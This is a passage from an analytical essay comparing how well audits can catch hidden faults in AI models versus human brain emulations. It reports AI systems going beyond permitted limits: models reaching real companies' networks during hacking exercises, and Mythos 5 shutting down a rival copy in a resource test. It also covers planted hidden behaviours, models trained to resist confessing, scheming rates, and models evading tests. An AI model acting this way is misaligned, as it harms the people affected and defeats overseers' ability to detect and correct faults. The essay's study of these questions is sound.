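The honesty tool made the agent worse because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Editing an emulation's brain to make it confess would probably cause a similar problem.

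Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned it from documents and had milder training against confessing. On the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

If these failure rates were the β of a real audit, passing would be only weak evidence that there is no fault. With *p* at 10%, passing an audit as good as the best tool would lower the chance of a fault to 4.5%. Passing an audit as weak as the average on the hardest models would lower it only to 8%.

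They aren't quite the right numbers for β, though. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a developer could use a stronger one and repeat the audit many times. A developer also only needs to notice that something is wrong, whereas the agent had to identify the particular behaviour. On the other hand, the agent could assume that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses. The test included no sound models, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have wrongly flagged one. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a narrow, planted fault may be easier to find than one that spreads through a model during ordinary training.

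One of the planted behaviours closely resembles a fault people might worry about in an emulated researcher. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this, and tools that examine the model's internals didn't help. The agent looking for the behaviour succeeded by having the model write the human's side of a conversation. The model kept inventing people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew where to look. On the models with the milder training against confessing, it then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

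People testing an emulation would think to look for the same fault, because they know that people flatter their bosses. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one, so familiarity with human faults probably gives the emulation a real advantage on β. This advantage depends on the emulation's faults being human ones, and a fault caused by gap-filling might not be.

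### Many imperfect tests

No single audit seems good enough, so Anthropic proposes using about half a dozen that are as different as possible. They would include examining the model's internals, trying to provoke it into misbehaving, and monitoring it after release. If any audit revealed signs of misalignment, the developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

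Combining tests can greatly reduce the chance of missing a faulty model if the tests miss faults independently. Suppose each of six tests misses half of all faulty models. Together they miss only 1.6%, and with *p* at 10%, the chance of a fault after passing all six is about 0.2%. But suppose one faulty model in ten has a fault that none of the six can detect. Then the tests together miss 11%, and the chance of a fault after passing is 1.3%, about seven times as high. Reducing it much further would require a way to detect the faults in that tenth, because a seventh test of the same sort would hardly help.

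Trying again is also risky, because repeated adjustment can select a model that evades the tests, just as it can with an emulation. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent and varied tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of attempts could produce a dangerous model that passes.

If a team discards each system that fails and builds an unrelated one with the same *p* and β, the one that eventually passes is no more likely to be faulty than one that passes the first time. But if the team adjusts the failed system to remove the symptom the test detected, β rises for any fault that remains. For an emulation team, an error in the scan would also be present every time it rebuilt the model.

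### Faults nobody planted

The essay also claims that there were essentially no known cases of a model developing, on its own, a misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. That was fair evidence that obvious faults were easy to catch, but known cases can't include faults that nobody had noticed.

Incidents in 2026 give better evidence about both *p* and β. The UK government's AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of publicly released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

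That is 21% of the runs, which measures how often one model behaved in a certain way in one kind of task. It doesn't estimate *p*, the chance that the model has a fault at all. The result suggests that serious faults are still common enough to worry about, but it isn't much evidence about β, because anyone who reads the records will notice a fault that appears in a fifth of them.

Reading all the records is difficult because some are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems, during exercises that an outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. That search had missed a set of records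 that also involved internet access, and the fourth case was in that set. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

The final search is fairly reassuring about break-ins of this kind, because they leave traces such as web addresses. It is much less so about the failures that matter most in a safety researcher, such as slightly careless work that looks fine, because they have no simple pattern to search for.

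Developers can both find faults in a model and train it to have fewer. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may not carry over to real work because models can sometimes recognise a test.

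An emulation team's main advantage is that it can judge the emulation against the original person. It would lose that advantage if it used this approach to train the emulation to be thirty times as honest as the original.

### What an outside review found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate arguments about *p* and β, though it doesn't use those terms. Some of its claims are about how likely severe hidden misalignment was to begin with, given the company's experience with earlier models and how it trained the new ones, and another is that the company's alignment tests would probably have revealed it. The report concludes that severe, hidden misalignment that is present in most situations is very unlikely. It is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which it acknowledges may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

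The company nevertheless raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade article, attributes the change to how the models behaved in controlled tests. In one test, several copies of Claude competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

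METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the models' training or the safeguards around them. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

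The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they didn't change any conclusions.

Their main reason for agreeing is that a faulty model could currently do only limited damage, which has little to do with *p* or β. That reason will stop applying as models improve. The same kind of reassurance could last longer for an emulation, because it would have roughly one person's abilities unless someone enhanced it. The reassurance would be weaker for a hundred copies working at five times human speed.

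### Is an AI easier to inspect?

The LessWrong memo argues that people can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and that they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing language models by the time anyone can make an emulation.

The claim about visibility is true of living brains but not of emulations, whose operators could read every number in the model, just as AI developers can. Interpreting those numbers is harder, and so far it is only partly possible even for AI.

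In *AuditBench*, tools that examine internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than conversation alone. They still helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this through conversation in only 1 of 16 runs. When it could also see which features were active inside the model, it noticed several related to AI policy and criticism of governments, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. But with two of the tools that only vary the prompts, it succeeded in 15.

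The memo's argument about effort is stronger. AI companies have hundreds of millions of records of their models at work, while nobody has run a human emulation. Auditors can plant faults in 56 models without harming a person, or at least with much less reason to think they are harming one, and each test costs far less than an hour of running an emulation would.

AI developers also have an original for comparison. They can save a model before a stage of training and compare it with the later version, number by number. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent did this and worked out what the training had been about far more accurately than by asking questions. An emulation team has only a reference record and sparse recordings of the original brain. But the earlier version of an AI isn't a trusted person, so the comparison can show what training changed but not whether the model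 was sound beforehand.

Progress on AI auditing may help emulations too. In the 2023 dialogue, Sandberg suspected that a few more years of practice at telling when language models are faking would be very useful, and perhaps essential, for designing tests of an emulation. If he's right, better audits would lower β for both emulations and AIs, and the choice between them would depend more on *p*.

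### Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

People who prefer emulations often assume that an AI is dangerous unless its motives are human. Carlsmith questioned this assumption in a talk in December 2025. He works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, and he wrote the essay the talk was based on before he joined.

He was responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarises their argument, training produces AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. Such an AI would most want a world that humans consider worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so building one would be fatal.

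Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have somewhat alien motives, though he notes that they learn from huge amounts of human writing and have so far made fairly reasonable assistants. He mainly objects to the argument's next step, which is to treat an AI as a future dictator with unlimited power, whose values would have to be exactly right. He wouldn't trust a human in that position either. Developers could aim for something less ambitious, an AI that follows instructions safely, helps people and lets them correct it or shut it down.

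He compares this with image-recognition software, which is alien in that someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The software still labels most new pictures correctly. An AI's motives could likewise be strange in some situations but not in the ones that matter, or strange in ways that don't lead it to seize power. Anyone who predicts disaster needs to explain why the motives would be strange in the situations that matter, and in a way that leads the AI to seize power.

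If this is right, an emulation's human motives are worth less than they seem, and some may be a disadvantage. Carlsmith observes that people don't let others shut them down and don't like being brainwashed. He describes one model for a safe AI as a conscientious objector, which refuses to do something terrible but doesn't resist when its developers retrain it. Few people would accept this for themselves, so an emulated researcher's resistance to being edited might be evidence that the copy was faithful.

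A common objection is that a powerful AI will search for ways around any rule that blocks its goal, and may find an action very similar to the forbidden one that the rule doesn't mention. Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem for an AI that single-mindedly pursues long-term results. He hopes developers can instead build one that rejects certain actions outright, much as an honest person refuses to lie without calculating how to minimise the number of lies in the world. Whether they can is partly an empirical question, which he thinks researchers can study by training models in different ways and seeing how they behave in new situations.

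That research depends on the models not misleading the researchers. Carlsmith says that an AI which behaves well in tests to gain power later would undermine the research, and that developers would need some other way to rule out such behavior. He also finds the prospect of very capable alien minds frightening and wants researchers to find alternatives.

In the discussion after the talk, he used a brain emulation as an example of how to introduce a powerful system safely. You could get to know the emulated person well and only then put them in a high-stakes situation. You shouldn't give them an intelligence-enhancing drug at the same time, because you would no longer know whom you were trusting. AI companies do something close to that whenever they replace a tested model with a more capable one. An unenhanced emulation could stay the same system for years, apart from drift, and evidence about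 it would build up.

### When each side is right

The AI currently has the stronger case, mainly because we have some evidence about it. Auditors know roughly how often they miss a planted fault in an AI, even if that rate is uncomfortably high, but nobody knows *p* or β for a human emulation.

The advocates of emulation would be right if the builders measured nearly everything, filled the remaining gaps from tissue, and copied someone whose judgement and honesty other people had tested for years. Their case would also be stronger if AI audits stopped working. Anthropic expects its own approach to start failing once models are much better than humans at reasoning about safety, since they might evade the tests in ways no human would think of. If β for an AI reached 100%, passing would be no evidence of safety, and the AI in the table at the start of this section would still have a 10% chance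 of a fault. Even the first emulation in the table, at 8%, would then be slightly safer.

The sceptics would be right if the builders had to train large parts of the emulation on overall behaviour, or if good people often changed for the worse as software. They would also be right if Carlsmith's less ambitious target were enough. An AI that does useful research and lets people correct it doesn't have to share a researcher's whole character, so its auditors would have less to verify.

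The emulation's *p*, the chance that it is faulty before testing, also depends on how many earlier emulations were faithful. For someone who began with no opinion about the copying method, *p* would fall from 50% for the first person copied to about 8% after ten faithful copies. If a faulty emulation has a 20% chance of passing the tests (β), the chance of a fault after passing would fall from 17% to about 2%. But someone would have had to establish that those ten were faithful, using the same imperfect tests, and ten people would have had to agree to a fatal scan. Researchers who want emulations to help with the arrival of advanced AI would probably be relying on one of the first emulations.
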